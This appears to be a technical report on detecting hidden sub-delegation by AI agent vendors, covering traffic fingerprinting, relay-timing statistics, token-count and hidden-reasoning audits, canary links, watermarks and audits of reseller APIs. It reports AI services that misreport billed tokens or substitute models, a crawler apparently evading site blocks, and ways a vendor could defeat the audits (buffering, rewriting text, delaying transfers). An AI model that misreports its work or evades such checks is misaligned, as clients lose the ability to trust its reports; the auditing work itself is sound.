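If the intermediary forwards each token immediately, the timing between the sub-delegate's tokens reaches the client almost unchanged. Waiting for the whole answer before forwarding it removes this timing pattern and increases the time to first token elevenfold, although the answer finishes no later.

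Buffering, or holding text back before sending it, is not a sign of relaying, because an honest vendor may do it to check an answer for errors or apply a house style. Large providers also combine neighbouring tokens into one packet and pad it to a standard size, so that eavesdroppers can't work out the text from packet lengths. If the contract-review agent returns its redraft as a finished file, the manufacturer has no gaps to measure.

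### Recognising a model or an agent from its traffic

Models seem to produce text with distinct rhythms. In *LLMs Have Rhythm*, Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues (2025) had six small models repeat identical text on the same graphics processor and found visible differences in the speed, regularity and spikes of their output. They then trained a classifier on 36 timing and size measurements from network traffic. They report that its accuracy remained high across 16 small models and ten proprietary ones, over connections including a local network, a remote network and a virtual private network. They also say that the rhythm depends on both the model and the hardware, so the same model could have different rhythms at two companies, or at one company after it buys new processors.

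In September 2026, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues published a larger benchmark, *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. They sent each of 60 prompts to ten models 100 times, recording 60,000 exchanges. Their classifier used only the sizes, directions and times of encrypted packets, and identified the model with 97.7% balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates for the ten models). This was also a closed-set test, and the researchers ran downloaded models on their own server instead of using cloud services.

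Timing contributed less to this result than one might expect. In an analysis with one recording for each combination of model and prompt, the researchers trained the classifier on different groups of measurements:

| Measurements used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 168 | 95.7% |
| Bursts (runs of packets in one direction) | 94.2% |
| Packet sizes | 87.8% |
| Timing | 66.5% |
| All except timing | 95.7% |

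Random guessing would score 10%, so timing carries some information, but removing timing did not change the overall accuracy. The models were distinguished mostly by how the service split their answers into packets. Some of these differences may have little to do with the models' behaviour. The smallest burst in each response was almost constant for a given model and took eight different values across the ten models. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest that records added by the serving software could explain this. An intermediary that repackages the answer would remove such differences.

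Even the timing differences are hard to interpret. The gaps between packets varied with the type of prompt even when the model stayed the same, and the researchers caution that they cannot separate token generation time from the effects of serving software and packetisation in their measurements. They therefore treat the pattern as a fingerprint of the whole deployed system, not of the model alone. As with the other fingerprints, a change when the agent reaches the staff contracts may come from the change in task rather than from sub-delegation.

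Adding instructions before and after each prompt also reduced the fingerprints' accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%, and changing the temperature reduced it to between 75.0% and 88.8%. A vendor's harness routinely makes both changes.

The study of agents closest to the manufacturer's situation is *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (October 2025). Zhang, Deng and colleagues recorded encrypted traffic between users and custom agents on OpenAI's platform. They wrote prompts to make each agent use its special functions, divided each recording into 1,800 time slices, and counted the packets and bytes travelling each way in every slice. In closed-set tests, a neural network trained on these counts identified which of 50 agents was in use with 86.7% accuracy, and which of five kinds of behaviour it was engaged in with 94.1% accuracy.

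Some of these agents called third-party services, and the calls left visible patterns in the users' traffic. A literature-search agent made a fast outside call and then wrote a long summary. A diagram agent described a layout, passed it to a slow outside service, and sent the user nothing until the picture came back. If the contract-review agent always pauses for eight seconds after it lists the employment clauses, it may be waiting for a third party's law checker or for the vendor's own. To learn the difference, a classifier would need labelled recordings of this agent with and without the outside call, which only the vendor could supply.

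### What a client sees that an eavesdropper does not

Researchers usually study traffic patterns as a threat to privacy. For example, *Whisper Leak* shows that someone who intercepts encrypted traffic can often tell whether a conversation concerns a chosen topic, using only packet sizes and timing. McDonald and Bar Or tested this on 28 models.

A client can test an agent better than an eavesdropper can, because it knows the topic, can read the answer, and can choose the prompt. It can also send the same prompt a hundred times and record exactly when each request left. Asking the agent to repeat a fixed passage, as in the rhythm experiment, would remove differences caused by the wording. Packet sizes are less useful to a client than to an eavesdropper because they largely reflect the wording and layout of the answer, which the client can examine directly, so the main new evidence is timing.

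Neither the client nor an eavesdropper on the client's connection sees traffic between the vendor and its suppliers. In a second experiment in the September 2026 benchmark, a classifier used traffic between a team of agents and their shared model to identify which of ten kinds of task the team was doing, with up to 90.7% accuracy. The manufacturer can't record that traffic because it is on the vendor's side of the interface.

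### Extra agents and slower models

An extra agent usually adds far more time than a network hop. In August 2025, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *1-2-3 Check*, compared one agent with three on ConfAIde, a set of tests that includes summarising a meeting without revealing a secret. In the three-agent version, one agent extracted the events, a second checked which were private, and a third wrote the summary. The average latencies were:

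| Model | One agent | Three agents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.88 s | 38.43 s | 9.9 |
| GPT-4o | 4.40 s | 24.43 s | 5.6 |
| Llama-3 70B | 17.60 s | 107.86 s | 6.1 |
| o3 | 14.74 s | 70.82 s | 4.8 |
| o4-mini | 8.01 s | 28.89 s | 3.6 |

These latency differences are large enough to notice with a stopwatch, but they can have more than one cause. Replacing one GPT-4.1 agent with one Llama-3 70B agent multiplies latency by 4.5, which is more than the effect of adding two agents to the o4-mini system. If the manufacturer's reviews slowed from four seconds to eighteen, the vendor might have added agents or just changed its model.

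Li and colleagues attribute the slowdown to agents rereading the transcript and waiting for one another's output, which would happen even if one company ran all three agents. Agents that work in parallel instead of in sequence could add much less delay.

Token counts are ambiguous in the same way. A single agent averaged 166 tokens per sample, two agents 552 and three agents 896. But a single agent told to reason step by step averaged 641, more than the pair. A client who took high token use as a sign of several agents would have suspected that agent rather than the pair.

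### How many requests it takes to detect a relay

A vendor that only forwards requests adds a delay to each response. This delay would be good evidence of sub-delegation if the client could isolate it, but it is small compared with the ordinary variation in response times.

Suppose relaying adds 60 ms to the average response and individual response times have a standard deviation of 800 ms. The client compares the suspect service with a direct reference, a service identical in every respect except that it doesn't relay. For a two-sided test with a 5% false-positive rate and 90% power (a 90% chance of detecting a real difference), the number of requests to each service is about

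n = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² × (800/60)² ≈ 3,700.

The values 1.96 and 1.28 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the two error rates. The client therefore needs about 7,400 requests in total. If the manufacturer sent only its 200 contracts to each service, it could reliably detect delays of about 260 ms or more.

If the vendor relays only one request in ten, the average delay falls to 6 ms and the number of requests needed rises to about 370,000 per service. This number grows as 1/e², as it does for other signs of partial relaying.

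These figures are optimistic because response times on real services are heavy-tailed, meaning most replies take a similar time but a few take much longer. A single reply that takes five minutes longer than usual raises the average of 3,700 replies by 81 ms, more than the relay delay. A client can reduce this problem by comparing medians or the fastest few per cent of replies, since a hop adds time even to those. It should also alternate between the two services so that a busy hour affects both equally.

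More data cannot make up for a bad reference, though. The direct service must match the vendor's service in model, hardware, load and distance from the client, and all of these must stay stable throughout the test. If the reference runs on slightly faster processors, enough requests will produce a statistically convincing difference between two honest services. The manufacturer has no direct reference, so the calculation is a best case that it can't achieve. A difference in average response time would in any case show only that the services differ, and the vendor's own security filter could cause that by adding 60 ms.

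### Two older ways to catch a relay

One solution to similar problems in security is the distance-bounding protocol, a technique associated with Brands and Chaum. A device sends an unpredictable challenge, and the other party must use a secret key to reply almost immediately. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply after time t shows that the party holding the key is within ct/2 of the device, where c is the speed of light. If the reply arrives after one microsecond, the party is within 150 metres.

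The method works because the correct reply takes almost no time to compute. A language model may take a second to begin answering, and light could travel 150,000 km and back in that time, so the bound would include every data centre on Earth. The vendor could add a fast cryptographic responder to its service, but this would only show where the responder is, and the vendor could still send the contract to a rival.

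Zhang and Paxson studied how to detect stepping stones, the intermediate computers that intruders log in through to hide where they are. An observer who can see traffic both entering and leaving such a computer looks for connections whose activity rises and falls together. This can work even when the traffic is encrypted.

It fits the relaying problem much better, but the client sees only its own exchanges with the vendor. Someone with access to the vendor's network records could look for a transfer to a rival's servers shortly after each contract arrived, and another back shortly before each review went out. A consistent match over many contracts would be good evidence that work left the organisation, and the destination address might help show who received it. The vendor could weaken the match by delaying transfers or mixing them with other traffic.

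The manufacturer might get a rough substitute for the missing data by timing the suspected rival's public service. If the vendor agent consistently slowed down when the rival did over many weeks, it might depend on the rival. The two companies could also have the same busy hours, so unusual slowdowns would be more informative than daily patterns, although a shared cloud provider could cause those too.

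### Token counts that do not fit the claimed model

If the vendor reports token counts and names its model, the client can run that model's tokenizer on the text it sent and compare the totals. If the tokenizer is not public, the client could use counts from a reference endpoint instead.

But the reported count usually includes the vendor's hidden instructions, so testing two texts is better than testing one. Suppose the claimed tokenizer splits an English clause into 1,000 tokens and a page of German text and numbers into 1,600, while another tokenizer splits them into 1,150 and 1,690. The vendor reports 1,350 tokens for the clause and 1,890 for the page. With the claimed tokenizer, the hidden instructions would have to be 350 tokens long for the clause and 290 for the page. With the other tokenizer, they would be 200 tokens long both times, which is a much simpler explanation.

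A mismatch like this is evidence that the service differs from what the vendor declared. It narrows the possible models but doesn't identify one, since models in the same family often share a tokenizer. A match is weaker evidence that the declaration is true, because a vendor can run the claimed tokenizer on the client's text and report that count whatever model it uses. The test is most likely to work when a vendor copies its supplier's counts onto the client's bill.

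The client might also learn how many times the system reads the contract. If adding a 1,000-token clause raises the billed input by 3,000 tokens, the system has probably read the clause three times. Three agents could have read it once each, or one agent could have read it three times.

Overcharging could also explain mismatched output token counts. The same text can be split into tokens in more than one way, and *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that charging by the token gives a provider a reason to report a split with more tokens than the one its model produced. The paper proposes charging by the character instead, which would remove that incentive but would also mean the bill no longer gives a clue to which tokenizer was used.

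*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) proposes an audit in which a trusted third party queries the provider repeatedly and checks the reported token counts as they come in. In the paper's experiments, the audit caught a dishonest provider after fewer than about 70 outputs, with the chance of accusing an honest one kept below 5%. This is far fewer than the thousands of requests needed to find a relay delay, but the audit detects misreported token counts, so it would miss a provider that relays all the work and reports every token accurately.

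### Hidden reasoning tokens

Token counts are much harder to check when the client can't see the text. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives the example of a request that used 2,624 reasoning tokens, which OpenAI bills as output but doesn't show to users. Without the text, the client can't use a tokenizer to check that count.

The paper proposes estimating how much reasoning a request should need. An estimate might expose a gross exaggeration, but it can miss smaller ones because reasoning length varies. *CoIn* (2025) proposes that a trusted auditor check cryptographic commitments to the hidden tokens and test whether their content is relevant to the question and answer. It reports detecting inflated counts up to 94.7% of the time. But *Token Inflation* (2026) finds that if the provider controls the evidence, passing such an audit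 does not prove that a model generated the billed tokens.

*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) distinguishes token inflation, in which a provider overstates how much hidden text a model produced, from call inflation, in which an agent service overstates how many hidden calls it made. If the contract-review agent's bill lists twelve model calls for one contract, the manufacturer can't easily tell whether all twelve happened, and the number doesn't show whether any went to another company.

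Comparing the token count with the response time gives a rough check. At 20 ms per token, 2,624 reasoning tokens take about 52 seconds. If the reply arrives in five seconds, generating that many tokens would require a rate of more than 500 per second. The provider may have inflated the count, used much faster hardware, or had several agents working at once. The manufacturer could reasonably ask which it was, but it couldn't tell from the bill.

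### What a price can suggest

A supplier's *list price* is the price it advertises publicly. Suppose the vendor says that it uses a certain closed model, and the model's developer charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A review that uses 40,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens would cost

40,000 × $3/1,000,000 + 5,000 × $15/1,000,000 = $0.195

at those prices. If the vendor charges $0.08 for the review, it may be using a cheaper model, at least for some of the work. It may also have a bulk discount, or be selling at a loss to attract customers. A low price is a good reason to run a model-identification test, but it is weak evidence of substitution by itself.

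A price above the list price is even less informative. An honest specialist would normally charge more than its model costs, because the vendor also has to pay for its harness, staff and support, and presumably wants a profit. The high price might also cover a second company's margin or a freelancer's time.

If the vendor claims to have built its own model and the manufacturer suspects it of relaying work to a rival, a price well below the rival's list price counts somewhat against the suspicion, because a vendor paying that list price would lose money on every contract. A higher price is consistent with relaying, but also with nearly every other explanation. Either comparison requires estimating how many tokens the work would use at the rival, and the manufacturer can't observe that number if it pays a flat fee per contract.

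Changes in price may be better evidence than the price itself. If the rival raises its output price by 20% but leaves its input price alone, and the vendor makes the same unusual change a week later, the vendor is probably passing on a cost, though it could be copying a competitor's prices. Even if it is passing on a cost, the manufacturer would still need to check whether its contract already names the rival as a supplier.

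## Planted markers and traces left with third parties

If the manufacturer puts a link to its own web page in a contract, the page's server receives the network address of any computer that opens the link. That address usually depends on who runs or rents the computer, so the visits may show that something from the contract left the vendor's organisation, and perhaps which company received it. Answers, response times and prices can't show who owns the machines that did the work.

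Security researchers call such a marker a *canary*. The idea goes back to web bugs, which are invisible images in emails. When a mail program fetches the image from its unique web address, the sender learns that somebody has opened the email. *PHANTOM* (2026) credits Spitzner with formalising the broader idea of honeytokens, such as fake accounts, files, database records and login details that nobody has a legitimate reason to access. At the Black Hat conference in 2015, the security company Thinkst presented a free service for making such markers. Thinkst's *Canarytokens.org* describes markers that send an alert when someone reads a file or queries a database. Krebs on Security (2023) describes another that looks like the key to an Amazon cloud account. The key gives no access, but trying to use it triggers an alert.

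These tools are meant to catch intruders, so any contact with the marker is suspicious. But the manufacturer hands over its contracts willingly, and an honest vendor might well open a link in one, so the manufacturer has to work out who made each visit and why.

### A canary test on the contracts

The manufacturer could run the test like this:

1. Write 20 realistic contracts between invented companies. In each, refer to a price schedule at a web address with its own long, random hostname, and use that hostname nowhere else.
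2. Choose ten of the contracts at random and send them to the vendor agent among ordinary work. Keep the other ten in the same folder as controls.
3. Record every lookup of a hostname and every request for a page, with the time, the network address and the *user agent*, the text with which a program identifies itself.
4. Compare the times with the vendor's reviews, and the network addresses with the networks that the vendor has declared for itself and its suppliers.

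According to Thinkst's *What are Canarytokens?*, a hostname marker sends an alert after a lookup alone, even if the computer can't open web pages, while a web marker also records a public network address. A page request is better evidence of who is visiting than a lookup, because a lookup usually arrives through a server that handles lookups for many computers.

The controls are necessary because any public server gets visits from strangers. *OllamaDrama* (2026), a study using decoy AI servers, reports persistent traffic from research scanners such as Shodan and Censys and from programs that index the web. Suppose five of the 20 hostnames receive visits, and all five are in contracts that the manufacturer sent. If sending a contract had no effect on visits, the chance of this would be

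(10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6) / (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) ≈ 1.6%.

The manufacturer could then be fairly confident that sending the contracts caused the visits. It should use one security certificate for the whole domain. Public logs list the names on new certificates, so separate certificates would reveal every hostname.

Even so, a mail filter might open every link on the way to the vendor. To check for this, the manufacturer can send another marked contract by the same route to a mailbox of its own. Other explanations need different checks:

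| What the manufacturer finds | What else could explain it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A visit from a cloud company's network | The vendor rents a server there | Whether the vendor confirms that the address was its own at that time |
| A visit seconds after the upload | A security scanner | Whether the review uses anything from the page |
| A visit from a search or browsing company | The vendor agent passed on only the link | Whether there is evidence that the company received the contract's text |
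| Text from the page in a review, with no new visit | A cached copy | Whether a contract with a new link gives the same result |

A visit shows that the link reached the visitor or someone acting on the visitor's behalf. If the vendor reviews the contract in-house but uses an outside browsing service to open links, that service may never receive the rest of the contract. In that case, the third claim is true only of the link, since the review stayed in-house.

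### Connecting a visit to an answer

The manufacturer can show each visitor a different page to find out whether a visit contributed to a review. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used this method to identify which crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) supply content to AI chatbots.

Researchers built 20 websites about invented people and companies. Each had ten details, such as a home town or a favourite food, that changed from visitor to visitor. They treated a visitor as new if it had a new combination of user agent and autonomous system number, which identifies the network a request comes from. After two months, they asked 22 chatbots about the sites. If a chatbot said that an invented person was from New York, and only one crawler had received a page with that detail, that crawler had probably supplied it to the chatbot.

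A chatbot could also invent a detail that matches a planted one by chance. Seiden and colleagues put the chance of matching a particular visitor at about one in a thousand for one detail and one in a million for two. But each site had an average of 592 visitors, and the smallest pool of details had 4,761 values, so an invented value drawn at random from that pool would match some visitor about 12% of the time. Two such values would match the same visitor only about once in 40,000 tries, so Seiden and colleagues were right to ignore single matches.

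The researchers recovered details from 18 chatbots. In their results tables, nine of these chatbots repeated details served only to another company's search engine crawler. Claude's use of Brave's search engine was already public, but Perplexity's and Qwen's use of content collected by Google's crawler was not. The researchers checked that the crawlers were genuine. Every request from "Googlebot" came from Google's main network. Brave doesn't publish its network numbers, so they searched for their sites on Brave and found details they had served to the supposed Brave crawler.

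These results show where a chatbot's information came from, but not where the user's question went. Perplexity might have sent the question to Google or bought search results from an intermediary. The information could also be old. Twelve of the 18 chatbots still returned details from the sites after the researchers took some offline and told all crawlers to stay away from the others.

The manufacturer could show each visitor a different late-payment rate on the price schedule. If the vendor's review quotes 4.35%, a rate the page showed only to a computer on a rival's network, that visit almost certainly contributed to the review. This would rule out a security scanner as the visitor, though the rival might have supplied only a browsing tool.

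### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

In August 2025, Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, used unpublished domains to test the AI search service Perplexity. Cloudflare's customers had complained that Perplexity could still get content from sites that blocked its crawlers.

In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, Corral, Singhal and colleagues describe how Cloudflare bought new domains that no search engine had indexed. It used a robots.txt file on each site to ask all crawlers to stay away, and it also blocked Perplexity's two declared crawlers. When Cloudflare asked about the sites, Perplexity still gave detailed answers about their content.

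Cloudflare reports that after Perplexity's crawler was blocked, requests arrived from a program that identified itself as Chrome on a Mac, using several networks and addresses outside Perplexity's published range. When Cloudflare blocked this program too, Perplexity's answers became less specific, which suggests that the program had been supplying content for them. In the same test, ChatGPT's crawler read the robots.txt file and stopped, and no other program made requests after it.

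Perplexity disputed the findings. Dataconomy's *Cloudflare accuses Perplexity of evading anti bot rules* (2025) reports that Perplexity spokesman Jesse Dwyer called Cloudflare's post a "sales pitch" and claimed that the post's screenshots showed no access to content. According to iTnews' *Cloudflare and Perplexity slug it out over alleged AI bot block evasion*, Perplexity also said that Cloudflare had wrongly attributed to it up to 6 million daily requests from BrowserBase, a company that provides web browsing for AI agents. In the same reply, Perplexity put its own use of BrowserBase at under 45,000 requests a day, according to TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*.

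The BrowserBase objection mainly concerns Cloudflare's estimate that the undeclared crawler made 3 to 6 million requests a day. Cloudflare attributed this traffic to Perplexity using machine learning and network signals, and outsiders can't easily check the attribution. The objection doesn't explain how Perplexity could describe unpublished sites. Dwyer's claim about the screenshots would explain this, but it contradicts Cloudflare's account of the answers. Cloudflare could have tested whether the undeclared crawler supplied Perplexity's answers by showing it text that no other visitor saw and looking for that text in the answers, but its post doesn't mention doing this.

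If BrowserBase opened some of the pages for Perplexity, a third party was doing part of the work. A visit from an undeclared address would then be a sign of sub-delegation, and Cloudflare would have been wrong only about who ran the program.

When Seiden and colleagues tested Perplexity in March and April 2026, its answers included details served to its declared crawler and to Google's, but none served to a generic browser. Perplexity may have changed its practice since Cloudflare observed its undeclared program, or the different results may come from how the tests were run. Cloudflare saw the undeclared program after blocking the declared ones, whereas Seiden and colleagues only asked crawlers to stay away.

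### Server logs, error messages and supplier lists

If the vendor agent collects contracts from the manufacturer's own server, the server's ordinary logs already record the user-agent string and network address behind each request. The user-agent string is easy to fake. Six of the 18 chatbots in the canary study repeated details served to programs that looked like ordinary browsers, and Kimi appeared to rotate through a long list of user-agent strings. A network address is harder to fake because the server has to send the page back to it, but if the visitor uses a proxy, the log shows the proxy's address.

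Error messages can reveal a supplier if the vendor agent passes them on unedited. Suppose a review fails and the manufacturer receives an error message showing that the vendor has exceeded its request limit at a rival company. The vendor's software was probably calling the rival at that moment. But some companies copy a popular provider's interface, including its error messages, so that existing software will work with their own service. A language model can also generate a false error message. The evidence is much stronger if the message contains a request number that the rival can find in its own records.

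Many vendors publish a list of sub-processors, partly because of the GDPR's rule on authorising them. If a canary visit comes from a listed company, the vendor has probably disclosed the arrangement. If the company isn't listed, the case for undisclosed sub-delegation is stronger, although the list may be out of date or cover only personal data, or the company might be working for a listed reseller. The manufacturer should save a dated copy of the list before the test, since the vendor can change it afterwards. Even an accurate list shows only which companies may receive data, not which of them received a particular contract.

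### Watermarks from an upstream provider

A model's provider can mark the text itself. In the common method that Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, describe, the provider divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens at each step and makes the model slightly more likely to choose green ones. A secret key determines the division. Someone with the key can count the green tokens in a text and calculate

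z = (g − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ)),

where n is the number of tokens, g is the number of green ones and γ is the share expected by chance.

If half the tokens are normally green, an unmarked 400-token redraft should have about 200 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 10. A redraft with 260 has a z-score of 6, which would almost never happen by chance. But if the vendor's house-style program replaces three quarters of the words with unmarked ones, the excess falls from 60 green tokens to about 15 and the z-score to 1.5, which is unremarkable.

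A high score supports the second claim, and also the third if only outside companies offer the model. However, the watermark could have come from the contract itself, if a supplier drafted a clause with the same model and the review quotes it at length. The manufacturer can avoid this by testing with contracts that its own staff wrote by hand. It would still need the provider to check the review for the watermark, unless the provider offers a public detector. Chocron and colleagues also point out that a watermark can at best identify the model, not the customer account that used it.

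### Why silence proves little

A sub-delegate that only reads the contract and writes a review has no reason to contact the manufacturer's server. It may have no web access, or the vendor may remove links before forwarding the text. In either case, the manufacturer could send ten thousand marked contracts without receiving a visit.

Suppose the manufacturer initially thinks that the vendor is as likely as not to be relaying, and that one sub-delegate in five would open the links. If the test produces no visits, the probability of relaying falls only from 50% to

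(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 44%.

Copying by an intermediary can be just as hard to detect. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) warns that a router that decrypts requests before forwarding them to a model can passively copy any secrets they contain.

The manufacturer could also plant a fake cloud key, which would expose an intermediary that tried to use it. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a measurement by Liu and colleagues in which 18 of 428 routers abused credentials that passed through them. But an honest legal agent would ignore the key, so an unused key wouldn't show that the contract had stayed in-house.

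### What the client, the vendor and the supplier can each see

A supplier that hosts a model can detect when the model is used to read a contract without disclosure, because the contract's text arrives on the supplier's servers under a customer's account.

| Evidence | Client | Vendor | Upstream supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to the planted link | Yes | Only those its own systems make | Only those its own systems make |
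| Calls from the vendor to the supplier | No | Yes, if it logs them | Yes |
| The account behind those calls | No | Yes | Yes |
| Which client the work is for | Yes, for its own contracts | Yes, if its logs keep the link | Only if the text reveals it |
| What the vendor told the client | Yes | Yes | Usually not |

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to combine an outsider's knowledge with the supplier's records. They designed it to trace harmful agents to the accounts running them, but it would also work for a suspected relay. In the manufacturer's case, someone would put a unique reference code in a contract, note when the vendor agent received it, and ask the suspected supplier to search its logs for a short period around that time. Finding the code in a request from the vendor's account would be direct evidence for both the third and fourth claims.

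In experiments by Chocron and colleagues, a simple text search found every code placed in conversations and in an agent's web challenges when nobody tried to remove them. Codes can disappear when software summarises or rewrites a page, so the researchers also tried marking conversations with combinations of topics, moods and writing habits. They gave each marked conversation five of these features and required at least three to match. This method identified 96.4% of marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5% of unmarked ones. After an adversary who knew the full list of possible features rewrote the messages, it identified only 19.2% of marked conversations.

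Even the 1.5% false-match rate would be a problem at a large supplier. If 100,000 sessions were active during the search period, about 1,500 would match by accident. A stricter setting with nine features reduced the rate to 0.2%, or about 200 sessions, but found only 79% of the marked conversations. A random code is much better evidence when it survives, because it is extremely unlikely to match by accident.

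The method works only if the supplier keeps logs and agrees to search them. Chocron and colleagues would limit requests to authorised bodies, such as law-enforcement agencies and platforms' abuse teams, so the manufacturer might need one of these to make the request, and would also have to guess which suppliers to approach. A supplier may have its own reasons to investigate, particularly if the vendor is breaking its terms, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes using account metadata to link proxy accounts to particular organisations.

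The account may not be in the vendor's name, though. If the vendor uses a gateway, the supplier may see only the gateway's account, and tracing the request to the vendor would require the gateway's records.

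## Hidden relaying found in live services

Since 2025, three groups of researchers have tested commercial services that resell well-known models, using only queries and the replies. In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it had found relaying on its own platform. The researchers could tell that a service behaved differently from the real model, but not where a request had gone. Anthropic could see requests arrive, but outsiders can verify little of what it reported.

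### An audit of resellers

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested what they call shadow APIs, which sell access to closed models such as GPT-5 in countries where the developers don't offer it. The resellers use their own accounts or credits and don't document where they send requests.

A shadow API differs from the contract-review agent because relaying is the service it sells. A customer who buys GPT-5 from a reseller expects the request to reach OpenAI. If the reseller answers with a small open-weight model on its own machine, it has cheated the customer, but the request may never have left the reseller. A failed audit then supports the first claim, that the service differs from what the vendor declared, but may count against the third.

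The researchers found these services by searching the code published with papers from two 2024 conferences. Of 92 projects that called a language model through an API, 21 used at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched other code on GitHub for the same web addresses, which led them to 17 services and 187 papers that had used them. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services.

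Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested eight models on each of three popular services, or 24 endpoints in all. Their main tool was LLMmap, which sends a fixed set of questions and finds the closest match in a library of known models. It matched all eight official endpoints to the right model, but it matched 11 of the 24 shadow endpoints (45.83%) to a wrong one:

| Sold as | Closest match | Endpoints |
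|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma 2 9B | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | 1 |

Another three endpoints matched the right model but were unusually far from its stored answers.

Only four of the 11 failures matched a model from a different developer. Two matched a larger and more expensive model than the one advertised, a substitution that a reseller trying to save money would be unlikely to make. Those two could be LLMmap errors, or the reseller might have sent the requests to whichever OpenAI model it could reach that day.

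### The service sold as GPT-5

The model that two resellers sold as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, an open-weight model with nine billion parameters. If this were correct, the resellers would be charging for a leading model while running one that fits on a single graphics card.

Other results from the same audit make this hard to believe. On the 2025 AIME, a US mathematics competition for school students, the two endpoints scored only 2.2 to 7.8 percentage points below the official GPT-5. A nine-billion-parameter model from 2024 would almost certainly do far worse. Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, scored 3.3% when Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested it. They acknowledge that the gap is smaller than expected, and suggest that a substitute may sometimes keep up with the claimed model on standard tests.

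The match was also loose. LLMmap measures the distance between an endpoint's answers and each entry in its library. The official GPT-5 was 13.1 from its own entry, while the two suspect endpoints were 20.9 and 23.5 from GLM-4-9B, their nearest entry. The true source could be a stronger model that the library didn't contain, or GPT-5 with settings or instructions that changed its answers.

Model Equality Testing also distinguished both endpoints from the official GPT-5, on the AIME and on graduate-level science questions. The audit therefore gives fairly good evidence that the two services differed from the official one, but poor evidence that GLM-4-9B was answering.

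The GPT-4o-mini endpoint that matched Qwen2.5-7B is a more convincing case. Its answers were closer to the Qwen entry than the official GPT-4o-mini's answers were to the GPT-4o-mini entry. Its AIME score also fell sharply, as one would expect from the weaker model.

### The right model with the wrong answers

All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test. But on medical exam questions, the official service answered 83.8% correctly and the resellers' versions about 37%. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that the resellers were using the real model with its hidden reasoning reduced or switched off, which would save money without changing the fingerprint much.

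The three resellers also failed to nearly the same degree, giving answers consistent with the official ones on 49.57% to 49.65% of the questions. Three independent businesses are unlikely to agree so closely by chance. They might all buy from one undisclosed upstream supplier. But 11 of the 17 services run versions of the same open-source relay software, so a shared default setting could also explain the agreement. The audit can't distinguish between these explanations.

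### Three price patterns

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues compared what the resellers charged with the official price of the advertised model, and describe three patterns:

| Pattern | Sold as | Price compared with official | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information premium | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.1 to 7.25 times | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Discount substitution | GPT-5 | The same | GLM-4-9B |
| Resale mark-up | GPT-4o-mini | 1.09 times | Qwen2.5-7B |

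In the first pattern, the reseller profits by overcharging customers who don't know the official price. The researchers describe the substitute as the cheaper model, but Google's list price was higher for Gemini 2.5 Flash than for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the swap would have saved nothing. In the other two patterns, the reseller charges roughly the official price and supposedly saves money by serving a cheaper model. The evidence for the second pattern is only as reliable as the match to GLM-4-9B.

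Price did not help predict how much accuracy a customer would lose (p = 0.49), so customers shouldn't rely on a high price as a sign of honesty. But a sample of 24 endpoints from three sellers could easily hide a moderate relationship, so the researchers go too far in saying the result "directly refutes" the idea that more expensive resellers are more faithful.

### How far the audit confirmed its verdicts

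Nobody outside the three resellers knows which models they were running. The researchers did not contact them, because a warning might have changed how the endpoints behaved. They did test their methods on six endpoints of their own, three that served the stated model and three that served a substitute. LLMmap reported a substitution where there was none in 3% of trials and missed a real one in 5%.

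LLMmap did much worse when Fang and colleagues compared it with their own method, wrongly flagging 5 of 16 honest endpoints (31%). Among 24 honest endpoints, a 3% false-positive rate would produce less than one false alarm on average, while a 31% rate would produce seven or eight, close to the 11 failures that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found. The two groups used different libraries and models, so neither rate necessarily applies to the live audit. The failures that other evidence supports, such as the GPT-4o-mini endpoint, deserve more confidence than the 45.83% total.

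### Ten gateways with unstable answers

Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, audited ten commercial gateways with GateScope (called VeriFlow in an earlier manuscript). They asked each gateway's models questions about mathematics, science, geography and recent events, and required step-by-step answers in a fixed format. A classifier used features such as the number and length of the steps to predict whether each answer came from the advertised model.

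The classifier attributed 97.1% of the official GPT-5's answers to GPT-5. Nine of the gateways offered the model. The classifier attributed more than 90% of the answers to GPT-5 at four of them, but only 48.0%, 34.9% and 13.1% at three others.

The gateway with 34.9% may have sent about a third of its requests to the real GPT-5, but a single substitute that sometimes resembles GPT-5 could produce the same figure, and so could the real GPT-5 with unusual settings. GateScope raised no false alarms on 12 honest endpoints, but Fang and colleagues didn't test it with hidden instructions.

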